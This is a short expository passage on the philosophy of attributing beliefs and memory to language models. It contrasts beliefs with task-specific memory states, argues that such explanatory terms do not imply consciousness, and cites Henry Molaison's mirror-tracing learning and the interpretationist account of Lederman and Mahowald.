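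A belief can be true or false, should change with evidence and combines with goals to produce actions. A state that stores a letter in the n-back task only has to affect the answer. Researchers could therefore have good evidence for a memory mechanism in a model that has no beliefs, and beliefs might explain a model's medical advice well even if the model has no store resembling human working memory.

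Explaining behaviour with one of these terms does not imply consciousness. In some experiments, a cue that people do not notice still draws their attention to its location. The patient Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new conscious memories after brain surgery, improved over three days at tracing a star seen in a mirror without remembering that he had practised. People also keep their beliefs during dreamless sleep. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish their interpretationist account from theories on which beliefs and desires require consciousness, and they make no claim about whether language models are conscious.
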